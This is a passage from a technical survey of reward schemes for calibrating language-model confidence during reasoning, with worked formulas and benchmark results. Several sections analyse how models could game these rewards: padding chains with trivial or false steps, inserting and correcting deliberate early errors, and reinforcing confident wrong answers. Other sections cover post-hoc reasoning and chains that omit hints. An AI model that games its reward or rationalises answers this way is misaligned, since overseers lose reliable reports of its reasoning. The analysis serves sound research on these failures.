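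On held-out mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's final confidence had an ECE of 0.028 with CALIBER and 0.092 with RLCR. The difference was smaller for the 30-billion-parameter model, whose ECE was 0.022 with CALIBER and 0.029 with RLCR, and its AUROC was slightly lower with CALIBER. The best training checkpoint for each method was chosen on these same problems, so the absolute figures are probably optimistic. Results on other datasets don't have this problem. On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE was 0.093 with CALIBER and 0.149 with RLCR, and the larger model's was 0.025 with CALIBER and 0.130 with RLCR.

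Finlay and colleagues tested whether the targets matter by swapping them. With swapped targets, the smaller model did about as well on mathematics, but both models had a higher ECE on all three unfamiliar datasets. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the smaller model's ECE was 0.529 with swapped targets and 0.296 with matched ones.

Reasoning changed confidence only modestly. On the unfamiliar datasets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when its answer was wrong. These changes are in the right direction, but a shift of a few points would rarely alert a reader to a mistake partway through the reasoning.

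### Confidence drawn from the reasoning

Lee and Lee ask the model for two figures at the end, a confidence $c_a$ in its answer and a confidence $c_r$ in its reasoning as a whole. They keep RLCR's reward for $c_a$ and subtract a further penalty:

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

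The constants $\lambda_{\text{pos}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$ weight the two parts. The first discourages confident answers based on doubtful reasoning, and the second discourages confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

With this method, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.18 on mathematics and 0.16 on other tasks, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for RLCR. It lost almost no accuracy relative to RLVR. Its AUROC was hardly better than RLCR's, but for Qwen3-8B, the AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.76 to 0.83.

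Part of the gain in ECE may come from a bias in the reward. If both constants are 1, a short calculation shows that the expected reward is highest at

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1+p(1-p)} \qquad c_r = p\,c_a$$

When an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model earns the most reward on average by reporting a confidence of 0.40 in the answer and 0.20 in the reasoning. The reward therefore favours underconfidence. This lowers ECE when a model would otherwise be overconfident, as most are on unfamiliar tasks, but it loses RLCR's guarantee that reporting the true probability earns the most reward.

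The reasoning confidence also has no separate label. Only the final answer determines the penalty, so chain C gets the highest reward when it reports full confidence in both its answer and its faulty reasoning.

### Confidence inside the chain

A single confidence score at the end of a chain of reasoning cannot show where the chain went wrong. Guo and colleagues trained a second model to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. The reward depends on the final answer and on whether the marker appears, with an extra deduction if the model uses it more than twice.

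| Final answer | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | 0 |

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $3.5p$ with the marker and $5p - 2(1-p)$ without it, so the marker raises the expected reward when $p$ is below about 0.57. The reward is the same wherever the marker appears in the chain, so the marker is in effect a one-bit report on the whole answer. Even so, the position of the first marker varied across the whole response rather than clustering at the end.

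Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may come from the model learning to finish its responses, since the share with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. A marker that comes before a wrong answer also may not be at the faulty step, and checking this would require step labels.

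Lee and Lee tested Behavioral Calibration, in which the model states its confidence throughout its reasoning and training combines these figures into one. In this comparison, the combined figure was no better than the one from RLCR. With Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods had similar ECE, but Behavioral Calibration's AUROC on mathematics was only 0.50, compared with 0.58 for RLCR. With Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar tasks, its ECE was worse, at 0.31 compared with 0.22.

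*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* scores partial reasoning chains without asking the model to state its confidence. It cuts a chain at set lengths, has the model answer several times from each cut, and trains a small network to predict the share of correct answers from the model's internal state. The reward is the network's average prediction at cuts where at least half the answers are correct, minus its average prediction at the other cuts. If these averages are 0.85 and 0.40, the chain earns 0.45. Like Math-Shepherd's soft labels, the predictions can be high even after a false step.

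### Why averaging over steps rewards padding

None of these methods gives each step a stated probability and scores it against a step label. RLCR suggests an obvious way to do so. Let the model write a confidence $q_j$ after each of $m$ steps, let a critic supply the labels $Y_j$, and subtract the average squared error:

$$R = a - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(q_j - Y_j)^2$$

The following argument is based on this formula, not on experimental results. For a fixed set of steps, honest reporting is still best. But the model also chooses which steps to write, and an honest report on a step with probability $p_j$ still has an expected penalty of $p_j(1-p_j)$. This penalty is zero for a step that is certain, so adding such steps lowers the average across steps.

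Suppose that in the pens problem the discount step has a 70% chance of being correct and the other three steps are certain. The expected penalty is 0.21/4, or about 0.053. Adding four remarks such as "12 is an even number" halves it to 0.026, and adding sixteen reduces it to about 0.011. The remarks needn't be true, because "12 is an odd number" with a confidence of 0 adds no penalty either. Padding also reduces the penalty for a serious error. A false step with a confidence of 0.97 adds 0.24 to the average penalty of a four-step chain but only 0.05 to that of a twenty-step chain.

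These amounts are small next to the reward of 1 for a right answer, but GRPO can magnify them. Suppose a group contains two right chains, one of them padded. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation, so the padded chain gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap between their rewards. The pressure to pad would therefore be greatest on easy questions, where every chain is right. Damani and colleagues left out that division in their training, which would weaken the effect but not remove it.

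### Can a different formula prevent it?

Adding up the penalties instead of averaging them removes the benefit of padding, since a step that is certain to be correct adds zero. But it encourages the model to write fewer, larger steps. Two independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being correct, add an expected penalty of 0.18 when written separately, but 0.154 when combined into one step that is correct only if both parts are. The total penalty can also exceed the reward for the answer. Ten steps, each with an 80% chance of being correct, add an expected penalty of 1.6, so a model would get a higher reward by giving its answer with no reasoning.

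Giving credit for correct steps, as RLCR does for correct answers, increases the incentive to pad. A step with honestly stated confidence then earns $p_j^2$ in expectation, and a trivially true step earns the maximum of 1. In the pens example, four trivial remarks raise the average from 0.87 to 0.94. If the credits are summed instead, each remark adds 1 to the total.

Penalising only the step with the largest error would also stop trivial steps from diluting a bad one, but it distorts the model's reported confidence. Suppose two independent steps each have a 90% chance of being correct. Both are correct 81% of the time, and in the other 19% of cases the larger error comes from a wrong step. If the model reports the same confidence $q$ for both, the expected penalty is $0.81(1-q)^2 + 0.19q^2$, which is lowest at $q = 0.81$. The model would learn to report, for every step, the chance that the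 whole chain is correct, so its reports would no longer show which step is doubtful.

A critic could instead exclude steps that make no progress, like those PRM800K's labellers marked as neutral. This would exclude "12 is an even number", but not the pieces of a useful step that has been split up. For example, "4 groups at 2 pounds each cost 8 pounds" can be split into three additions, each of which is correct and makes some progress.

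A more promising remedy is to prevent the calibration penalty from influencing which steps the model writes. The error in $q_j$ would be used to train only the tokens of that number, while the text of the step would get its advantage from the final answer or the step labels. The penalty would then no longer encourage padding, because it would not affect the probability of writing it. Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation for whole answers, applying the squared-error reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, whereas applying the same reward to the full response had reduced it to zero. The ECE was 0.08 and the AUROC only 0.53, both worse than RLCR's, though this version started from a model already trained with RLVR. CREDO also gives the answer and the confidence separate training signals.

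The steps and the confidence numbers would not be completely separate, because the same parameters produce both. If most steps are easy, they would also dominate the training of the confidence numbers, so hard steps might need extra weight. Labelling would also be harder, because this scheme needs a judgement on every step, while RLCR needs one check per chain. Chen and colleagues measured 2.9 seconds per step for a judging model. At that speed, judging 32 chains of twenty steps would take about half an hour for a single question, unless many copies of the judge ran at once.

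## Rewarding how confidence develops along the chain

Several methods avoid judging every step by relying on the final answer, which a program can check. Some cut a chain at several points and measure how close the model is to the answer at each one. Another uses the result of checking the answer to score the text that led to it.

### Settling on an answer too early

A model can settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to go with it, instead of using the reasoning to reach the answer, as it should. Gai and colleagues call this premature confidence. To measure it, they take answer-probe confidence at eleven evenly spaced points in a finished chain, from 0% to 100% of its length. The confidence at each point is the share of forced, immediate answers that match the chain's final answer.

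They then compute Spearman's $\rho$, a rank correlation between the readings and their positions. $\rho$ is 1 if confidence rises at every cut and near 0 if confidence shows no trend. A chain counts as prematurely confident if $\rho$ is below 0.4 and as progressively confident otherwise.

This is a rough way to sort chains. If the readings rise from 0.90 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, $\rho$ is 1 and the chain counts as progressive, though the model was already confident in its answer before it began reasoning. If the reading is 0 at the start and 1 from the first tenth of the chain onwards, $\rho$ is 0.5, so that chain is progressive too. The premature group contains chains with little or no upward trend, whether their confidence was high throughout or erratic.

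### What the auditors found

Gai and colleagues collected chains from two 32-billion-parameter models on four tests: CSQA (common sense), GPQA (graduate-level science), LSAT (law school admission puzzles) and MuSR (long stories such as murder mysteries). The auditor, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke each chain into single statements and checked each against the question and the earlier statements.

| Test | Flaws per chain, premature / progressive | Chains with a flaw, premature / progressive |
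|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 / 0.17 | 40.0% / 16.2% |
| GPQA | 2.78 / 2.50 | 91.5% / 81.9% |
| LSAT | 5.84 / 4.36 | about 94% in both |
| MuSR | 1.14 / 1.05 | 66.1% / 63.3% |

Prematurely confident chains had more flaws on all four tests, but the difference was large only on CSQA. On MuSR, they had fewer flaws than the other group at some other values of the $\rho$ threshold.

Chains with wrong answers tend to have flawed reasoning, so wrong answers alone could produce this pattern. Gai and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on correct answers only. Premature chains were still flawed more often than progressive ones, but the size of the difference depended on the threshold. On CSQA, 10.0% of premature chains and 4.8% of progressive ones had a flaw. The figures they highlight, 12.5% and 3.7%, come from a threshold of 0.5, where the gap is widest. On GPQA, the rates were 71.4% for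 premature chains and 56.8% for progressive ones at the default threshold, and 64.5% and 61.0% at 0.5.

The pattern also held on CSQA with a second auditor, DeepSeek-R1, though the gap was smaller (30.0% against 20.4%). On the other three tests, DeepSeek-R1 flagged about 90% or more of the chains, too many to compare the percentages usefully. On CSQA, the two auditors agreed on whether a chain had any flaw in 83.8% of cases. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement, because two auditors who each flagged a fifth of the chains at random would agree on 68%.

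The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicts the chain's reasoning. One CSQA question asks what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder causes a person to go to jail rather than preventing it, and then answered "go to jail". Such a contradiction would be expected if the answer came before the reasoning.

Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. The question is which idea a man called James might *not* like. According to the chain, he would probably favour the "control model", and the final answer is "manual". Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but if James likes the control model, it makes sense to choose something else as the idea he dislikes. "Manual" may differ from the dataset's answer, but it doesn't conflict with the reasoning.

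The audit shows a correlation across different questions, so it can't establish that early commitment causes the flaws. A model that doesn't understand a question might both guess immediately and reason poorly. Experiments that alter a model's internal state give more direct evidence. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a simple classifier could read a model's decision to call a tool from its internal state, sometimes before the first token of reasoning. When they altered that state and the decision changed, the chain often supported the new decision rather than opposing it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that when researchers push a model towards a wrong answer, the chain can justify it with false premises or with true premises that don't support the conclusion.

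However, early commitment does not necessarily damage the reasoning steps. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases where the reasoning is often sound but the model does not use it when answering. In those cases, the readings would reveal an answer disconnected from the reasoning, but not a faulty step.

### The training rule

Gai and colleagues turn the readings into a training signal for GRPO. During training they cut each chain at six points, at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. The reading $c_k$ is now the share of forced answers that match the *correct* answer, instead of the chain's own. Each chain gets a penalty

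$$P = \eta\,(0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 - 0.1c_4 - 0.3c_5 - 0.5c_6)$$

and training subtracts it from the advantage of every token in the chain. The constant $\eta$ sets its strength. A negative penalty is a bonus.

| Confidence in the correct answer | Six readings | Penalty with $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Certain throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Never reaches it | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Steady rise | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.70 |
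| Jump halfway | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.90 |
| Has it, then loses it halfway | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.90 |

Despite its name, "progressive confidence shaping" gives a larger bonus for a sudden jump in confidence halfway through the chain than for a gradual rise. The weights add up to zero, so the bonus depends on the difference in confidence between the second half of the chain and the first, and the overall level does not affect it.

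The paper describes the signal as free of external labels. Training with it requires no step labels or auditor, but it does require the correct answer to every training question, as RLVR does. Gai and colleagues' practical reasons for using the signal are that the existing answer checker can score the readings, and that a chain that fails in the end can still earn some reward if it came close to the right answer on the way.

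The change also makes training penalise something different from what the audit measured. Suppose a model settles on 4 pounds at the start of the pens problem and stays certain of it throughout. In the audit, this would be a clear case of premature confidence. In training, the model's confidence in the correct answer, 6 pounds, is 0 at every cut, so the penalty is 0 and only the ordinary reward for the final answer discourages the mistake.

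### From Countdown to competition mathematics

The largest gains came on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On the harder version, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 19.1% of puzzles after training with ordinary GRPO and 61.1% after training with the new rule. The share of chains with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%, and among chains with correct answers it fell from 23.5% to 9.2%.

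Some of the improvement could come from the partial credit for failed chains. To test this, Gai and colleagues applied the rule only to chains with correct answers, and accuracy was still 24.0 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. They conclude that discouraging premature confidence is useful by itself.

The size of these gains is hard to explain. On hard Countdown, $\eta$ was 0.01, so the rule could change an advantage by at most 0.009. In a group of eight chains with one success, that success has an advantage of 2.65, about 300 times as much. The rule can matter more when all eight chains fail, because their ordinary advantages are zero and the rule supplies the only signal. But that can't explain the gain in the second experiment, which left out failed chains.

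More likely, the ordinary training run had gone badly, and a small change was enough to prevent that. After ordinary GRPO, the model solved 19.1% of puzzles in one attempt and only 24.0% in 128 attempts, so it was mostly repeating the same answers. Gai and colleagues also found that GRPO sometimes taught the model to skip its reasoning altogether. An appendix puts the accuracy of ordinary GRPO on the hard version at about 30%, which would reduce the gain to about 31 points. Several runs of each method would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

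Gains elsewhere were smaller. On the easier Countdown puzzles, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.4%. On multiple-choice science questions, three Qwen3 models gained between 2.9 and 5.8 points, and for the smallest model, the share of correct answers that had flawed reasoning fell from 58.3% to 43.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard mathematics problems rose from 32.2% to 35.1%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The model also gained two problems out of 30 on another competition, HMMT, but the researchers had used HMMT to choose which checkpoint to test.

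Gai and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much a task rewards reasoning over a quick guess, and how often the model already produces chains with rising confidence early in training. On hard tasks such chains are rare, so GRPO has few to reinforce, and models increasingly commit to an answer early in the chain, even though these are the tasks where reasoning would help most.

They also tested whether the method makes chains more likely to mention what influenced the answer. They added misleading hints to mathematics problems, such as a wrong answer credited to a professor, and used a program to search the chains for words such as "professor" or "the hint". The rate of mentions rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME problems and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a harder set of school problems, so most chains still left the hint out. Over 95% of a sample of 50 flagged chains did mention the hint,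 but this check doesn't measure how many mentions the search missed.

### When early certainty is justified

The rule gives no bonus to a chain in which the model is certain of the answer from the start, and the largest bonus in the table to one in which it becomes certain halfway through. If every chain in a group is right, the ordinary advantages are all zero, so only the bonus affects which chains training favours. With $\eta = 0.5$, the value for most of the science and mathematics runs, the chain that was certain throughout gets 0 and the chain with the jump gets +0.45. Training then makes late certainty more common, even on questions where early certainty was correct.

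Such questions are common. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their chains, using forced answers and a classifier that reads the model's internal state. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, both methods identified the final answer near the start, long before a separate model reading the chain could. On GPQA, confidence built up much more gradually. Stopping the chain once the classifier was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

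On forecasting questions, too, reasoning often changes little. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that on 67% of questions, the model's immediate answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 points on questions like those in training.

Gai and colleagues found that premature confidence became more common as Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and they treat this as a problem that gets worse with scale. But larger models can also answer more questions correctly before reasoning through them, which could explain the increase. The trend held among correct answers, which fits this explanation equally well.

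The danger was small in their mathematics experiments, because they used only problems that the model solved in fewer than 40% of attempts before this training. They didn't filter the science questions this way, and accuracy rose there too. So the rule hasn't visibly made models less accurate, but it may encourage unnecessary reasoning on easy questions.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, take the opposite approach to early commitment. They accept that a model may find the answer quickly and train it to stop writing soon afterwards. They find the earliest point in a chain where the model, if cut off and made to answer, is correct, and they label all later steps as padding. They then train a small classifier to predict these labels from the original model's internal state. During GRPO, chains with too much predicted padding get no reward, even if their answers are correct.

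On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of chains that the classifier flagged for padding fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. A GPT-4.1 judge without access to the classifier's scores also rated more chains as faithful (73%, against 49%). The final model solved 24 of 131 problems, compared with 28 for ordinary GRPO, so stopping sooner may have reduced accuracy, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0%.

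Parekh and Goyal separate the timing of an answer from the logic that supports it. A proof can be valid even if it continues long after the model could have given the answer, and a short argument that stops at the right moment can still be invalid. The same distinction applies to Gai and colleagues' readings, which measure when the model arrives at an answer but don't directly measure whether a particular step is valid.

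### Could a model learn to fail the early probes?

The bonus depends on low readings early in the chain. A model can produce them by working the answer out late, or by writing something that makes its own forced answers wrong. GRPO changes only the probability of the chain's tokens and doesn't train the forced answers, but it can still make openings more likely if they happen to be followed by wrong forced answers.

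Suppose a model has the correct answer to the pens problem, 6 pounds, from the start. A direct solution has readings of 1 throughout and earns no bonus. If another chain includes the error "25% of 8 is 4" early on and corrects it later, its readings might be 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The penalty is then −0.40, which acts as a bonus, so the rule gives a chain that makes and corrects a mistake a higher advantage than one that makes none.

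Gai and colleagues don't report such behaviour, and the fall in flawed chains is evidence against it. However, they instruct the Countdown auditor to dismiss a flaw if a later statement corrects it, so the audit would miss this behaviour.

Parekh and Goyal take more precautions. Their classifier reads the internal state of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the chain, so training can change the classifier's input only by changing the text. They also made new labels with forced answers before, during and after training, and the old classifier still separated the two kinds of chain perfectly. A frozen copy would stop a model from learning to give bad forced answers under the same text, but a false start in the text could mislead the copy too. Detecting this would require checking whether false starts became more frequent during training.

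### PACR and the probability of the true answer

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, reward a model whenever a step raises its confidence in the correct answer $a^*$. They take a reading after every step and compute the gain in log-probability:

$$C_k = \log p(a^* \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_k) - \log p(a^* \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1})$$

The sparse version of the method adds to each chain's reward in proportion to its share of steps with a positive gain. The dense version gives each step its own advantage, based on its gain and the discounted gains of the steps after it:

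$$G_k = \sum_{j \ge k} \gamma^{\,j-k}\, C_j$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0, only the step's own gain counts. With 1, all later gains count in full.

Here are some invented readings for the pens problem, where the correct answer is 6 pounds. Chain A is sound, chain C makes two errors that cancel out, and chain D ends in the wrong answer.

| Chain | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Steps that raise confidence |
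|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 3 of 4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 of 4 |

The sparse version ranks the three chains correctly. It separates A from C, which a reward for the final answer alone can't do. Yoon and colleagues found the same tendency in real chains. Among those with correct answers, the chains that GPT-5 judged coherent had a larger share of rising steps than those it judged spurious.

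The dense version does less well in this example. If $\gamma$ is 1, the gains from a step to the end of the chain add up to the final log-probability minus the log-probability just before that step. For step three this is $\log(0.99/0.5)$, or 0.68, in both A and C, so "25% of 8 is 4" gets as much credit as "25% of 8 is 2". If $\gamma$ is 0, the false step gets −1.61 and the true one gets +0.59, as one would want. But for either value, the biggest gain in the example goes to chain C's false subtraction, "8 − 4 = 6", at 2.29. The correct subtraction in chain A gets only 0.10, because the model was already nearly certain before that step.

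Yoon and colleagues rescale each question's step scores to run from 0 to 1, so a step with falling confidence earns little or nothing but gets no penalty. When they allowed negative scores, accuracy rose faster at first but levelled off sooner. They suggest that penalties discourage the model from exploring. Without penalties, a false step in a chain that reaches the correct answer still gets the positive advantage from that answer, which limits what the model can learn about errors.

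Large gains do seem to mark important steps. In one solution, the step that introduced Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's roots to its coefficients, had a gain of 4.83. That means the correct answer became about 125 times as likely. When GPT-5 compared pairs of steps, it usually rated the one with the larger gain as more critical. But a step can be critical without being valid, as chain C's last step shows.

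The paper also offers a proof that good steps raise confidence. Suppose the model already knows the correct answer and writes its next step accordingly. By Bayes' rule, the gain from that step is

$$C_k = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k \mid x, a^*, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1})}{\pi_\theta(s_k \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1})}$$

The average of this quantity over such steps is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. So on average these steps don't lower the model's confidence in the answer.

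However, the algebra doesn't require the answer to be correct. A model that expects the answer to be 4 pounds will, on average, write steps that raise its confidence in 4 pounds. The link to sound reasoning depends entirely on the further assumption that a capable model reasons soundly when it knows the right answer. The proof applies equally to a model that rationalises instead.

On five mathematics benchmarks, averaged over three training runs, the dense version raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 49.6% to 52.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 54.6% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B. The baseline was a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Most of the gain for the first two models comes from AIME 2024, where they solved three and four more of the 30 problems, respectively. The Qwen3-4B result is better evidence because its accuracy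 rose from 46.8% to 55.0% on OlympiadBench, a much larger set.

### Spreading the verdict back over the chain

In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an add-on that estimates, at any point in a chain, how likely the chain is to be correct, without needing intermediate readings. A special token activates the add-on, which uses the internal state the model has stored while writing. The model stays frozen, so the training improves the confidence estimate without changing the reasoning.

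The target for the estimate comes from the final answer alone. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. After $t$ of the chain's $T$ tokens, the target is

$$c_t = 0.5 + (y - 0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

It starts at 0.5 and moves in a straight line to 1 or 0. If all four steps in the pens problem have the same length, the targets are as follows.

| After step | Chains A and C (right answer) | Chain D (wrong answer) |
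|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Chain C's false third step raises the target from 0.75 to 0.875, as the true third step does in chain A. Chain D's first two steps are correct, but they lower the target to 0.25. The formula counts every token of a successful chain as progress and every token of a failed one as decline.

The first two steps are the same in all the chains, so the add-on can't match both sets of targets. Squared-error training teaches it to predict their average. After step two, the target is 0.75 for chains that succeed and 0.25 for chains that fail. If three of four chains succeed, the best score is $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25$, or 0.625, although the chance of success is 0.75. Scores in the middle of a chain are therefore not calibrated probabilities, even when training works perfectly.

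The target also favours shorter solutions. Suppose two chains are both certain to succeed and have reached 1,000 tokens. The one that will finish at 2,000 tokens has a target of 0.75, and the one that will finish at 4,000 has a target of 0.625. Zhuang and colleagues prove that this holds in general and consider it useful, because a program that stops weak chains early will then tend to keep the shorter ones.

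A simpler target would be $y$ itself at every token. The best estimate is then the chance that the chain will reach the right answer from that point, which Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate from sampled continuations. In votes on AIME 2024 and 2025, the sloping target did slightly better than this constant one (83.3% against 81.4%, and 69.3% against 68.5%). The target's exact shape seems to matter little, though a curved slope gave higher accuracy than a straight one in both years when the program picked the single best-scoring chain instead of voting.

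The method works well for choosing between finished chains. Zhuang and colleagues sampled 128 chains per problem from Qwen3-4B, dropped the lowest-scoring half and weighted the remaining votes by score. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 83.3%, compared with 75.4% for a plain majority vote and 77.8% for DeepConf. The method also beat both on AIME 2025 and with two other models, usually by smaller margins. They scored each chain by its last 100 tokens, where the target is close to the final verdict regardless of chain length, so the built-in bias toward short chains can't explain much of this gain.

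Early scores are less reliable. In another test, a program dropped the lower-scoring half of the chains after every 300 tokens until one was left, which cut the amount of text by nearly 90%. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 67.0%, better than the 60.3% for a single chain but well below the plain majority vote over all 128 chains.

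## What happens when confidence itself is the reward

The methods described so far compare the model's confidence with an independent check, such as a verified answer, a step label or a critic's assessment. Some researchers leave out the check and reward the model for being confident. This training needs only questions, so it can use problems whose answers nobody knows. But it rewards confidence in wrong answers as much as in right ones.

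Suppose a model wrongly answers "4 pounds" to the pens problem, with a confidence of 0.9. RLCR would penalise that confidence. If the reward is the confidence itself, the model receives 0.9, as it would for a correct answer with the same confidence, and greater confidence would increase the reward.

### Why it can work at first

Because the software samples each token, a model sometimes gives a wrong answer even when the right one is its likeliest. Training that makes the likeliest answer still likelier, known as sharpening, removes those mistakes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out the mathematics for a reward based on majority voting. A chain earns 1 if its answer is the most common one among the sampled chains, and 0 otherwise. If that answer has probability $p$, then one complete round of training changes it to

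$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the previous model. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose this factor is 2, and the model always answers the pens problem with either "6", which is correct, or "4".

| Rounds of training | Probability of "6" if it starts as the likelier answer | Probability of "6" if "4" starts as the likelier answer |
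|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The same reward raises accuracy on questions like those in the first column and lowers it on questions like those in the second. If 70% of questions are like the first column and 30% like the second, accuracy starts at 54% and rises towards 70%. If the split is 40% and 60%, accuracy falls from 48% towards 40%. In the long run, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer was right before training.

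Calibration can get worse even when accuracy rises. In the 70% case, the model's most likely answer starts with a probability of 0.6 and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 0.1. After long training, its probability is close to 1 but it is still right 70% of the time, so the gap grows to about 0.3. The model also gives every answer about the same confidence, so its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

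He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and training keeps making it more likely. Real updates go only part of the way toward that limit in each round, so they take longer to approach it. In the same result, chains that reach the majority answer keep the same probabilities relative to one another. If the four chains for the pens problem start out equally likely, chain D disappears and chains A, B and C end up with a third each, so chain C becomes more common despite its false discount of 4 pounds.

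To observe sharpening, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one problem per run, rewarding high average token log-probability. In 22 runs, training only raised the model's confidence in its initial answer. In the other three, the answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

Training on one problem could also correct the model's answer to another. In six runs where the chain with the highest reward was mostly wrong, the model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. But these were the same two problems that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so a small change to the model may have been enough to correct them.

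### Intuitor and CORE-PO

Zhao and colleagues call their method Intuitor. It is GRPO with a single change: each chain's reward is its self-certainty. They trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, without using the answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, they report these accuracies:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
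| GRPO with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor came within about three points of ordinary GRPO on mathematics and did clearly better on the two programming tests, even though it was trained only on mathematics. It also learned faster, scoring 81.1% on GSM8K after ten updates, compared with 75.8% for GRPO.

Part of the gain comes from learning to give a usable reply. Before training, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K, but after training it scored 71.1%. A base model is probably more confident in coherent text than in gibberish, so rewarding confidence can fix this problem without information about which answers are right.

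Jang and colleagues try to reward good reasoning as well as confident answers. In their method, CORE-PO, they sample five chains per question and ask the model whether each chain's reasoning is correct, and whether its answer is correct given that reasoning. They multiply the two P(True) values to score the chain, then use DPO to make higher-scoring chains more likely. If chain A gets 0.9 for its reasoning and 0.95 for its answer, its score is 0.86. If chain C gets 0.3 and 0.95, its score is 0.29, so the model learns to prefer chain A, whereas a majority vote would treat the two chains alike.

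They compared CORE-PO with a similar method that prefers chains whose answers win a majority vote.

| Model and training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | MATH, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 84.2% | 84.5% | 32.4% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, voting | 85.7% | 86.0% | 33.7% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CORE-PO | 86.8% | 87.5% | 35.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 90.0% | 89.1% | 30.6% | 45.4% |
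| Qwen2.5-7B, voting | 91.0% | 91.0% | 34.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CORE-PO | 91.3% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 49.6% |

On average, CORE-PO beat the untrained models by 2.7 and 3.9 points, and the voting method by about one point. It had no advantage over voting on the hardest mathematics problems. The model being trained also judges its own steps, which is a weakness. If it assigns high confidence to the claim that a quarter of 8 is 4, the false step gets a high score and training reinforces it. CASPO avoids this problem by using a separate critic.

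### How each reward goes wrong

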